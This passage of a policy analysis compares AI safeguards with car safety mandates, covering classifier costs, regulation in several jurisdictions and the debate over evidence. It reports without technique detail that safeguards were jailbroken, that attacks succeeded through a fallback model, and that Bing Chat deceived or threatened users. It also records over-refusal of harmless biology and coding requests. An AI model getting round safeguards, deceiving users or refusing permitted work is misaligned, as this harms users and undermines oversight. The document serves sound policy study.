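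The safeguards also required more staff. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem in the month before launch by moving people from other teams. It also began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days to help detect attacks. The organisation behind the ARC-AGI reasoning tests declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic would have kept its private questions under this rule.

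Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around its safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone until July 1. Anthropic said the Amazon method only got the model to do routine defensive work that other models could already do. The company still trained a new classifier, which blocked the method more than 99 percent of the time but also flagged harmless coding requests more often.

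Later versions of the safeguards were more precise but still reduced performance. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a blog post on the September release of Fable 5.1, reports Anthropic's figure of 60 percent fewer false alarms on cybersecurity. Fable 5.1 still scored 55.8 percent on a test of difficult technical work, compared with 60.9 percent for Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards. Anthropic attributed the gap to tasks on which an earlier version of the safeguards had intervened. Each score has a margin of error of about two points, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

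Sending requests to another model can also create a new weakness. In one of Anthropic's tests of attacks on Fable 5.1, every successful attack was against the fallback model. The classifier had sent the most suspicious requests to this model, which was easier to manipulate. Refusing those requests would have avoided the problem but would have been less useful to people who had made them innocently.

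### A break-even calculation

A safeguard's total cost matters only in relation to the harm it prevents. The example below is for a large provider that uses a narrow classifier to prevent its AI from helping with weapons. Anthropic measured the 1 percent and 0.05 percent figures, and every other number is an assumption.

| Yearly cost | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 1 percent of a $20 billion computing bill | $200 million |
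| False refusals | 0.05 percent of 400 billion requests, at $1 each | $200 million |
| Staff and testing | Assumed total | $100 million |
| Total | | $500 million |

Suppose the catastrophe is an attack that kills 100,000 people, and each life is valued at $10 million. The harm is then $1 trillion. The safeguard pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of such an attack by at least 0.0005 ($500 million divided by $1 trillion), or 1 in 2,000.

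Whether it does so depends on how likely the attack was without the safeguard. These are the results if the safeguard halves that likelihood.

| Yearly chance without the safeguard | Yearly chance with it | Expected harm averted per year | Benefit compared with cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 | $5 billion | Ten times the cost |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | $500 million | Equal to the cost |
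| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | $50 million | One tenth of the cost |

A tenfold drop in the assumed probability therefore turns an excellent investment into a poor one. Five years without an attack would not show which row is right, because the chance of that is about 95 percent in the first row and 99.95 percent in the last.

*Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes a September 2026 report by Anthropic on five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. These cases make the risk harder to dismiss, but we can't estimate its yearly probability from them without knowing how many such projects would succeed and how much the model's help mattered.

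ESC did not have this problem because the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration could start from police counts of crashes, and its high estimate of deaths prevented was less than twice its low one. A similar calculation could be possible for some AI safeguards. If a protection for users in crisis cost $20 million a year, it would have to prevent two deaths a year to justify that cost at the same value per life, and researchers could in principle count those deaths.

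The cost of classifiers is much more certain than their benefit, and engineering has greatly reduced that cost. At the January 2025 figures of 23.7 percent for computing and 0.38 percent for refusals, the same provider would have paid about $6.4 billion a year. To justify that expense, the safeguard would have needed to lower the yearly chance of an attack by about 1 in 160. A regulator who found the original classifiers too expensive in 2025 might reasonably have reached the opposite conclusion a year later, even without new information about the danger.

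A broad safeguard is harder to justify than a narrow one. If it sent 2 percent of requests to a weaker model, and each of those requests lost the user an average of 25 cents, that alone would cost $2 billion and raise the break-even point to about 1 in 435. Broad blocking may still be worthwhile for a model that makes an attack much more likely, but researchers and other users would bear most of the cost, which would not appear in the developer's accounts.

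The calculation also assumes that people the safeguard stops do not get the same help elsewhere. If half of them did, the benefit would fall by half.

### Which developers use which safeguards

Anthropic has published the most detail about its classifiers. According to its help pages, they run on every request to Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 and check files, search results and anything else the model reads. Fable 5 and 5.1 have the same checks, with broader restrictions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the November model, Fable 5.2, kept strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Vetted organisations can apply to use Mythos 5.2, the same model under a different name, for beneficial work in those fields.

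Safeguards have varied even among Anthropic's models. When Fable 5 came out, the older Opus 4.6 had no safeguard that blocked hacking requests. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 said that the model's safeguards were still more likely to intervene than those on Opus 5. The company had left a wider margin around dangerous requests because Fable 5.1 was more capable.

OpenAI also uses two stages against biological misuse. According to Anthropic, a fast classifier first checks whether a conversation concerns biology, and a second classifier that uses more compute examines those that do. Anthropic's first stage instead looks for attempts to get around the safeguards. A standard that specified either company's design would therefore exclude the other's.

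Practice at Google and xAI is harder to compare. In FAR.AI's tests, jailbreaks were far cheaper to find for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 than for the best-protected models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It is unclear from the results whether Google and xAI run classifiers on those models, but whatever safeguards they run give much less protection against this kind of attack. A rule that only required "a classifier" could leave most of this gap in protection in place.

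Provenance marks are more widely used. Google puts a watermark in Gemini's text, and OpenAI began attaching signed records to its AI-generated images in 2024. Both companies belong to the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a group founded in 2021 that publishes a common format for such records. Watermarks have no common format, so one company's detector generally can't read another company's mark.

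Companies protect minors in different ways. OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT in September 2025. Two months later, Character.AI withdrew its main feature, open-ended conversations with invented characters, from users under 18. Counting both companies simply as "having protections for minors" would hide this difference.

### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models are the hardest case for any requirement. A classifier safeguard normally runs on the developer's own computers, so someone who downloads the model can run it without the classifier. They can also retrain the model to stop refusing. A car owner might disable ESC too, but has little reason to and would have to do it one car at a time, whereas one person who removes a model's safeguards can publish the altered copy for everyone.

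Open-weight models are already good enough to draw legitimate users away from models with safeguards. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a molecular biologist asked several models to research a method of breaking open human cells in clinical samples. Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while every other model answered. The biologist scored two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 85 percent on their highest settings, compared with 75 percent for Opus 5. DeepSeek's answer cost five cents.

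One question marked by one expert is too little evidence to rank the models, but it suggests that a false refusal may not hinder a researcher much when a good substitute exists. Malicious users have access to the same substitutes, so the safeguard on a leading model prevents harm only to the extent that the model has dangerous capabilities that freely available models lack.

Anthropic used this reasoning in its response to the Amazon report. It found that several other models, including Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software vulnerabilities as Fable 5. If open-weight models reach a dangerous ability a year after the leading protected models, a requirement that covers only the protected models delays access to that ability by about a year. The delay may be valuable because defenders can use it to repair software or prepare vaccines, but unlike ESC, it does not provide lasting protection.

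A rule could also cover companies that run open-weight models for customers, since they control the computers and could add a classifier. The bede.im test used models through such a service. Such a rule would stop people who lack the equipment or skill to run a large model themselves. It would do much less against well-funded groups, which Anthropic considers one of the main dangers in biology.

Researchers are trying to build protection into the model itself. Some train the model so that a dangerous ability is hard to restore through later retraining, but these defences have often failed when attackers changed their methods. Other researchers leave dangerous material out of the training data, so an attacker has less to recover. This has held up better, but a user may be able to supply the missing information, and the omissions can make the model worse at legitimate science. Neither approach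 is ready to support a rule that safeguards must withstand attempts to remove them.

### Maturity by the standards used for cars

AI safeguards meet only some of the conditions that made ESC ready to require in 2007.

| | Classifier safeguards | Provenance marks | Protections for minors and people in crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several suppliers | Yes, but few strong ones | Yes | Yes |
| Reliable in service | Improving, with frequent changes | Poor once someone removes the mark | Little public evidence |
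| Shared definition | Early draft for rating failures | For signed records only | No |
| Length of record | Less than two years for current designs | Several years | About a year for many of the controls on minors |

Classifiers come closest on computing cost, but their reliability is hard to judge while developers keep adjusting them. According to the write-up of the bede.im test, an Opus model refused to explain a basic genetics term in the same week that it freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses. Adjustments can improve a safeguard within weeks, which no carmaker could do with brake hardware, but a year of experience may then cover several different safeguards that were each used only briefly.

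The lack of a shared definition caused trouble during the suspension of Fable 5, when Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to rate how serious the Amazon finding was. Anthropic has since worked with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a scale from 0 to 4 for jailbreaks that help with hacking. The rating depends on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find.

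The draft measures the first of these against the tools available at the time. In one of its examples, a jailbreak that led a model to discover a software flaw called Log4Shell would have been serious in December 2021, before anyone else could find the flaw, but would score zero today because every scanner detects it. This is a sensible way to rank emergencies, but a safeguard judged on this scale could pass or fail depending on what other companies had released in the meantime, whereas a car that passes the ESC test one year will pass the same test the next.

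## Laws that already require AI safeguards

By December 2026, the European Union, China, California and New York had passed laws on AI safeguards. The laws on provenance marks are the closest to a car safety standard, because they require developers to build a particular kind of device into the product. The chatbot laws require a few fixed features along with written procedures, and the laws on the most powerful models mainly require documents.

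### Europe's marking duty

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. It requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", allowing for cost and the state of the art.

The duty began on August 2, 2026, so companies nominally had two years to prepare. But according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), detailed instructions came only on June 10, which left companies 53 days. In late July, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended the deadline to December 2 for systems already on the market. That extension has ended, so the duty now covers both old and new systems.

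The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) contains the instructions for complying with the law. Signing is voluntary, and following the code is not conclusive proof of compliance. For images, audio, video and formatted documents, signatories must use both a signed record and a hidden watermark, because no single technique has all four required qualities. Plain text can't carry a signed record, so it needs only the watermark, and very short text needs neither. Each developer must also offer a free detector, but may restrict the plain-text detector to verified experts because its results can mislead.

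The code makes software that detects AI content without relying on a mark optional, because its drafters judged it not yet mature. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) similarly left out roll stability control, which it thought unproven. The code also gives signatories until February 2, 2027 to make their detectors work together. One way is to put a public signpost in each file that identifies the right detector, so that nobody has to try every company's.

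The code requires companies to test their marks and detectors but sets no minimum performance. They must report how often their detectors err on varied content, including content that has been compressed, cropped, paraphrased, or printed and scanned. They must also assess deliberate attempts to remove or forge the mark. Until recognised benchmarks exist, each company can use its own, subject to review by the authorities. Suppose one company's detector misses 1 percent of cropped images and another's misses 30 percent. The code sets no maximum error rate, so an authority would have to argue that the second detector falls short of the state of the art.

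For images, the code largely matches existing practice, since the leading developers already used signed records, watermarks or both. It requires more for text. Anthropic did not explain how it would mark Claude's text until the duty took effect, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026). By November 18, the European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories, 103 of them to the part on marking. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed, but xAI was not on the list. A company that does not sign has the same legal duty and must find its own way to show that it complies.

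### Labels in China and California

Four Chinese government agencies issued measures for labelling synthetic content in March 2025, and the measures took effect that September. Providers must attach a label that people can see or hear, and record in the file's metadata which service made the content. China had required labels on some synthetic content since 2023, so six months' notice was probably enough for most companies.

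A national standard that accompanies the measures requires the lettering on an image to be at least 5 percent as tall as the image's shorter side, or 54 pixels for an image of 1,080 by 1,920 pixels. A label on a video must stay on screen for at least two seconds. These tests are the most objective in any of these laws, since anyone can repeat them and get the same answer. But they show only that the label was there at the start, and a user can crop it off. Users can also ask for content without a visible label if they accept responsibility for it, in which case the provider must keep a log for at least six months.

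California's governor signed the state's AI Transparency Act, Senate Bill (SB) 942, in September 2024 out of concern about deceptive deepfakes, according to the National Law Review. The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) was due to take effect in January 2026, but the legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) postponed it to August 2, 2026, the same day as the European duty. The act covers images, video and audio from systems with more than a million monthly users. Providers must put a hidden mark in the content and offer users a visible one, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). They must also supply a free detector.

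The law requires the hidden mark to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", to the extent technically feasible. People can often remove today's watermarks, so without the feasibility condition, companies would have to develop better ones. The condition lets a company argue that nothing better than an ordinary watermark is feasible.

The 2025 bill also covers marks after content leaves the developer. From January 2027, platforms with more than two million monthly users must look for signed records, show users what they find, and not knowingly remove the records. Websites that offer AI models for download may not knowingly host one that does not mark its output, so the law also covers open-weight models. From 2028, new cameras and phones must embed a record by default.

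The California Legislature's analysis of the 2025 bill argues that AI has made fakes drastically cheaper and virtually impossible to tell from authentic recordings. That supports the need for safeguards, but there was no field evidence that marking AI-generated content reduces deception. The California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026) states that transparency alone cannot prevent election fraud or misinformation. It also quotes the chairs of the European working group on marking, who credit California's law with helping to shape their rules. Developers can therefore use much the same system in both places.

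### A ban on image generators without safeguards

The regulation that extended the marking deadline also banned the sale of certain AI systems, effective December 2, 2026. Providers may not sell a system intended to make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. They also may not sell a system that foreseeably and repeatably produces such material without significant technical modification, unless it has "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures" and other safeguards against doing so.

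This is the closest current law comes to requiring that an AI safeguard work. The European Parliament and Council mention refusal training, filters on prompts and outputs, and cleaning the training data, but require none of them. Measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. The rule therefore makes the best current practice the legal standard, which should rise as the best developers improve. Companies had a little over four months from publication to comply.

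NHTSA would have had trouble issuing such a rule for cars, because the ban specifies neither the equipment nor a pass mark. "Sufficiently" could mean one success in a hundred attempts or one in a million. Testing is also legally delicate, because the tester has to try to make illegal images. The regulation allows such tests for child sexual abuse material only where national law provides a defence. Legislators again justified the ban more by the harm, chiefly the spread of "nudification" apps, than by any measured success of the safeguards.

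### Rules for companion chatbots

New York passed its law on AI companions in May 2025, and it took effect in November. It covers chatbots that simulate a lasting personal relationship, for instance by remembering past conversations and asking about the user's feelings. The operator must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service. The operator must also tell users that the chatbot is not human, at the start and at least every three hours.

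California's SB 243 was signed in October 2025 and took effect on January 1, 2026, giving chatbot operators less than three months' notice. Operators must have and publish a protocol for preventing their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm. For users they know are minors, they must also provide a reminder every three hours to take a break, and must take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

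Both laws mostly require what leading chatbots already did, since these already referred people to crisis lines. The reminders are easy to test, because an inspector can open an account and keep chatting for three hours. Recognising crisis messages is harder, and there is no comparable test for it. Neither law sets the share of these messages that a chatbot must recognise or defines which messages count.

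California's law also gives companies a reason not to check users' ages. Its protections for minors depend on what the operator knows, so a company that never checks may have fewer duties than one that does. A regulator who wanted age estimation to become standard would have to require it separately.

The evidence behind the California law consisted largely of individual deaths. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son killed himself after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot, campaigned for it. The law on backup cameras had a similar origin, but NHTSA gathered crash and test data before writing the camera rule. California did not gather such data on chatbots first, but from July 2027 operators must report every year how many times they referred users to a crisis service. A rising count could mean better detection or more people in distress.

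### Frontier developers

California first tried to require safeguards on the most powerful models through SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed the ability to shut it down fully. The developer would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent the model from causing or enabling mass casualties or comparable harm.

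The shutdown requirement was the more testable of the two. An inspector could order a drill and time it, although the bill set no time limit. For models on the developer's own computers, the requirement would also have written existing practice into law, as Anthropic showed in June 2026 when it suspended Claude Fable 5 for everyone. A developer cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded, and the bill did not require it to. Reasonable care comes from negligence law, in which a court decides after an accident whether the defendant did enough, so a developer cannot use it to establish beforehand that its classifier is good enough.

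Newsom objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, even if their use was harmless, and ignored smaller models that might be just as dangerous. He convened a group of experts, whose 2025 report favoured transparency and incident reporting. That September he signed SB 53. Since January 2026, it has required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model above the same computing threshold to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of the model's risk assessment. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger to life.

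All of these are process requirements. SB 53 does not require a classifier, but it penalises a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. The law therefore requires a large developer to run a classifier on every request only if it has promised to in its framework. The developer can also change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on condition of amendments that removed the prohibition and made the rest similar to California's law. The New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

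The EU's rules for the most capable general-purpose models also mostly govern process. Since August 2025, developers have had to assess and reduce serious risks, and a separate code of practice explains how. Uuk reports that in July 2026 the code's signatories discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, under which a developer could consider relaxing its protections if competitors released unsafe models. The EU's AI Office said it would allow this only in exceptional circumstances and with proper evidence. By contrast, a carmaker must fit electronic stability control (ESC) even if its rivals do not.

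### Why the laws require procedures

The main reason is that nobody has agreed on a test for the safeguard itself. A legislature can order a company to publish its test results without defining a good result. Even the stricter drafts in California and New York avoided the problem with phrases such as "reasonable care" and "unreasonable risk".

Politics mattered too. Large developers opposed SB 1047, but most of them already published frameworks like those in SB 53, so the later law largely required what they were already doing. State legislatures also have no equivalent of NHTSA, which has engineers and a test track. The European ban on image generators shows that legislators can require an effective safeguard without a test if they are willing to leave companies uncertain about what is enough. That was politically easier because almost nobody defends the kind of image involved.

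In the EU, too, passing a law has not ensured that the tests are ready on time. The law's duties for "high-risk" AI, such as systems that sort job applicants, were due to begin in August 2026. In July the EU postponed them to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products, largely because the technical standards were late. The proposed delay to the automatic emergency braking requirement has a different cause, since that test already exists but the cars may not be ready to pass it.

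| Law | In effect | Notice given | Compared with existing practice | What an outsider can test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU marking duty | August 2026, or December for older systems | 24 months | Codifies for images, demands more for text | Whether a mark is present |
| EU ban on unprotected image generators | December 2026 | 4 months | Codifies the best practice | No set level |
| China's labelling measures | September 2025 | 6 months | Codifies | Size and duration of the label |
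| California SB 942 | August 2026 | 22 months | Mostly codifies | Whether the mark and detector work on unaltered files |
| New York companion law | November 2025 | 6 months | Codifies | The reminders |
| California SB 243 | January 2026 | Under 3 months | Codifies | The reminders and the published protocol |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | 3 months | Codifies | Whether the documents exist |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | 12 months | Codifies | Whether the documents exist |

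Carmakers had more than four years before every light vehicle needed electronic stability control (ESC). AI laws give developers much less notice, but developers also need less time to roll out a change because they can update software for all their users at once. The notice is still short for anything a company has to invent, which may be another reason these laws seldom go beyond existing practice.

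### Drafting a classifier standard

A legislature might do better by following the ESC standard, which has a definition, a test, a malfunction warning and a phase-in. The draft below applies the same four parts to a classifier that guards against help with biological and chemical weapons. Its numbers are only illustrative.

| Part | Draft requirement | Is there an objective test? | Would it go stale? |
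|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Training used more than 10²⁶ operations | Yes, from training records | Yes, as smaller models become more capable |
| Definition | Automated checks on every input and output, which can stop an answer and which users cannot turn off | Yes, by inspection | Slowly |
| Protection | At most 3 universal jailbreaks in 1,000 hours of expert attack | No | Yes, within months |
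| False refusals | Blocks at most 0.1 percent of ordinary requests and 5 percent of harmless biology questions | Nearly, once experts agree on the questions | Slowly |
| Malfunction | Sends itself a known dangerous request every five minutes, and stops answering if it is not blocked | Yes | No |
| Phase-in | Six months for everything except the protection limit | Yes | No |

The definition has to describe what the safeguard does, because requiring "a separate model" might exclude Anthropic's probe. The draft allows both Anthropic's design and OpenAI's, but it also allows a safeguard that checks everything and blocks almost nothing, so it needs a test of how well the safeguard protects.

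The draft fails on that test. Even if attackers found universal jailbreaks at a steady average rate, luck would affect whether a system passed. The table shows the chance of passing.

| Average time to find a universal jailbreak | Chance of passing if none is allowed | Chance of passing if 3 are allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 37% | 98% |
| 333 hours | 5% | 65% |
| 100 hours | Less than 0.01% | 1% |

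A test that allows three jailbreaks separates strong systems from weak ones fairly well, but the result still depends on who attacks. Anthropic's production version would have passed against the company's own paid attackers but might have failed against the UK AI Security Institute's experts. The test would not be repeatable enough to satisfy the rule from the Chrysler case, because teams of attackers differ and each team learns from its earlier attempts.

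A fixed set of automated attacks would make the test repeatable, but if the regulator published the attacks, developers could train their classifiers to block those and little else. If it kept them secret, developers couldn't know whether their own tests matched the official one. Publishing the test for electronic stability control (ESC) was safer because carmakers had to fit the hardware anyway. For AI safeguards, the regulator could publish old attacks for practice and keep new ones for the official test, as examiners do. Developers would then have to aim above the required standard in their own tests, and they might do so by blocking more harmless questions.

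The limit on false refusals deals with that, much as the responsiveness criterion does in the ESC test. It needs both parts because a limit on ordinary requests alone might have missed Fable 5's heavy blocking of biology questions if few users asked them. Experts would still disagree about which questions are harmless.

The malfunction duty is the easiest part to enforce. Anthropic's installation error in its early trial shows that such failures happen. If a service answers a billion requests a day and its classifier stops working, about 3.5 million requests could pass unchecked in five minutes. The check would detect a failed classifier, as the dashboard light does for ESC, but not a new jailbreak. To deal with new jailbreaks, the standard would need something more like a recall, with a deadline for fixing a serious weakness once someone reports it.

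Developers already run similar systems, so every model covered could meet the definition and the malfunction duty within six months. The protection test could begin by requiring developers to undergo the attack and publish the result, with the same independent team testing all of them. Once several rounds had shown how much results vary, the regulator could set a pass mark and revise it every year. Yearly revision would be unusual for a car standard, but without it the pass mark would soon measure only resistance to obsolete attacks.

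### Enforcement so far

As of early December 2026, the newest duties had been in effect for only a few days, so there is little enforcement to judge. The possible penalties differ widely. The EU can fine a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for failing to mark content (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that maximum would be €600 million. California's marking law sets $5,000 per violation and counts each day separately, so a single violation that lasts a year would come to about $1.8 million. The EU maximum for breaking the ban on image generators is €35 million or 7 percent.

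American authorities have also used laws that set no standard for AI safeguards, as they did with the export controls on Fable 5. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on October 14, Tech Policy Press reported. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions and assisted with suicide and violence, or failed to discourage them. OpenAI says it has built industry-leading protections for different ages and wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules.

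If the cases go to trial, the courts could examine how the protections performed with real users, which the chatbot statutes do not do. The states can demand internal records, and OpenAI has the usage figures that outside researchers lack. A settlement might also require particular safeguards from OpenAI, though not from its competitors. Suing resembles NHTSA's retreat from standards to recalls in the 1980s. A lawsuit needs no test agreed in advance, but it corrects one company at a time, after people have been hurt.

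### Federal proposals and the fate of state laws

Two drafts in Congress would change this arrangement. One of them, a House draft released in June 2026 by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* explains that large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and states could not make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models". The draft would require twice-yearly audits of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and Roll Call reports that a safety group complained it did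 too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

A Senate draft went further in September. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The duty of care revives the central idea of SB 1047. Blocking a model before release would be a stronger power than NHTSA has over cars. To use it consistently, officials would need a test for deciding which models are unsafe, which the drafters of a classifier standard also lack. Congress had passed neither draft by early December.

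The House draft's wording suggests that SB 53 and the RAISE Act are the most likely to be overridden, since they regulate developers of powerful models. The laws on marking and companion chatbots concern products in use, so they might survive, but a court would probably have to decide where development ends. Federal vehicle law also overrides state law, but more narrowly. A state may not set a different standard for an aspect of performance that a federal standard already covers, but it may set its own where no federal standard exists. Under the same approach, federal law would override a state's requirement for an AI safeguard only after a federal agency had written its own.

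## Whether AI rules should wait for this kind of evidence

No AI safeguard has the record that electronic stability control (ESC) had in 2007, and some people conclude that governments should wait until one does. They argue that safety mandates succeed when regulators know that a device works, what it costs and that manufacturers can supply it reliably. In their view, regulators do not yet know all this about AI safeguards, so a mandate issued now would fail or would lock in weak methods that engineers would otherwise soon replace.

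### The case for waiting

Car safety offers some support for this view. The early rules on truck brakes and airbags put unproven equipment on the road, and the court defeat of the truck brake rule delayed antilock technology in the United States by more than a decade.

AI rules run the same risk of locking in a weak method. If a legislature had required classifier safeguards in January 2025 and defined them as separate models, which is how Anthropic then built them, the law might have prohibited the design Anthropic had a year later. That design relied partly on the main model's own workings and needed much less computation.

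*Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?* (2024), a post from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, uses the example of early regulations that required a man with a red flag to walk ahead of each car, which held it to walking pace. Officials were guarding against a danger they knew, runaway horses, although a trained driver had more control over a car than a coachman had over horses. The rule delayed the benefits of faster travel and gave pedestrians a false sense of security. Some AI rules may have the same fault. For instance, the companion chatbot laws require reminders every three hours, but nobody has shown that these protect anyone.

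Caution can also lead to deaths by delaying something useful. In R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*, Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer recall two 2017 bills that would have created a federal framework for judging the safety of driverless cars and overridden some state rules. Safety groups, unions, trial lawyers and insurers objected, and both bills failed. More than 278,000 people died on American roads from 2018 to 2024. Frazier and Thierer call the victims of excessive caution an "invisible graveyard", and fear that the more than 1,500 AI proposals then pending across the country will lead to more such deaths.

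They concede that the bills would not have prevented all of those deaths, and the share prevented would probably have been small. If the bills had led driverless cars to cover an extra 1 percent of all miles in those years, with 80 percent fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, about 2,200 lives would have been saved (278,000 × 0.01 × 0.8), or roughly 320 a year. That yearly loss is serious, and close to the number of lives the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) expects its automatic braking rule to save each year.

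But the example does not really support leaving AI safeguards optional. The lack of a federal law held back driverless cars, and the failed bills would have supplied one. Frazier and Thierer also want real-world results to decide policy, but there were few in 2017 because hardly any cars were driving on public roads without a person ready to take over. Their argument is strongest against safeguards that block useful work, such as the first version of Claude Fable 5's biology restrictions, and much weaker against a narrow classifier that refuses one request in 2,000.

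### Where the argument is weak

The success of electronic stability control (ESC) shows that good evidence helps a mandate, but not that a mandate must fail without it. NHTSA required backup cameras based on tests and projections, without the crash record it had for ESC. Complete evidence also tends to arrive late. By the time NHTSA had it for ESC, most new vehicles were going to get the device anyway.

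The second step holds better for some safeguards than for others. For narrow classifiers, developers have measured the computing power required, the refusal rate and the resistance to skilled attackers, but not the effect on actual harm. Whether the third step holds depends on how the rule is worded. A law that describes what a safeguard must do, and lets a regulator revise the required level of performance, is much less likely to lock in a weak method than one that specifies a design.

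The argument also assumes that waiting will produce the missing evidence. It did for ESC, because thousands of people were dying every year in the crashes that ESC might prevent. There may be no such record before a catastrophe. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which had flown nine times before it exploded in 1986. Those successful flights had made engineers more willing to neglect warnings.

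The earlier break-even example shows how little a regulator might learn. There, a narrow classifier costs $500 million a year and halves the chance of an attack that would do $1 trillion of harm. Suppose a regulator thinks the yearly chance of an attack without the classifier is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. The classifier would have a net benefit of $4.5 billion a year at the higher risk and a net cost of $450 million a year at the lower one, which averages to a net benefit of about $2 billion a year.

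Suppose the regulator waits three years and no attack happens. The chance of this was 97 percent at the higher risk and 99.97 percent at the lower one. The probability that the higher figure is correct therefore falls from 50 percent to 0.970/(0.970 + 0.9997), or 49 percent. The regulator has learned almost nothing about which figure is correct and has given up about $6 billion in expected benefits.

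The starting figure of 50 percent is a guess. With these numbers, the classifier is worth requiring only if the higher risk estimate has at least a 1 in 11 chance of being correct, and some experts would put the chance lower. But three years without an incident would hardly change their estimate either, so waiting would not settle the disagreement.

Waiting for evidence makes more sense where harm is common enough to measure, as it is for users in crisis. Someone still has to run the study and publish the result, and at present only the AI company can.

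### Who controls the evidence

NHTSA could study ESC without the carmakers' permission because the police had recorded the crashes and the agency could buy the cars. Hadfield (2026) points out in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that researchers can take most complex products apart and test them, but cannot reproduce the largest AI models. Researchers can send a chatbot test messages, but they cannot see how often real users send similar ones, which filter produced a refusal, or whether the company changed the model after the test.

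Companies also have reasons not to look for bad news or share it. In February 2023, users of Microsoft's Bing Chat found that it sometimes deceived or threatened them. Casper and colleagues note that Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. They also quote legal advice that warns companies against writing down the dangers of their products, since an opposing lawyer may find the documents. Internal documents had already helped the plaintiffs in a car safety case, *Grimshaw v. Ford*, which concerned the Ford Pinto's fuel tank.

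Lawsuits do not reliably produce the missing evidence. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026), a study of court cases about automated systems, finds that claims often fail before trial. To get access to the company's records, the plaintiff needs evidence that only those records contain. A developer that keeps poor records, or keeps them private, can therefore benefit from a policy of waiting for proof.

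Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence on AI with the tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation. They quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". The comparison is a good reason to ask who gains from waiting, but it does not show that the people now asking for evidence are wrong. The evidence that AI will help someone commit a mass killing is much thinner than the strong evidence scientists had by the mid-1960s that smoking killed people.

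### The debate over evidence-based AI policy

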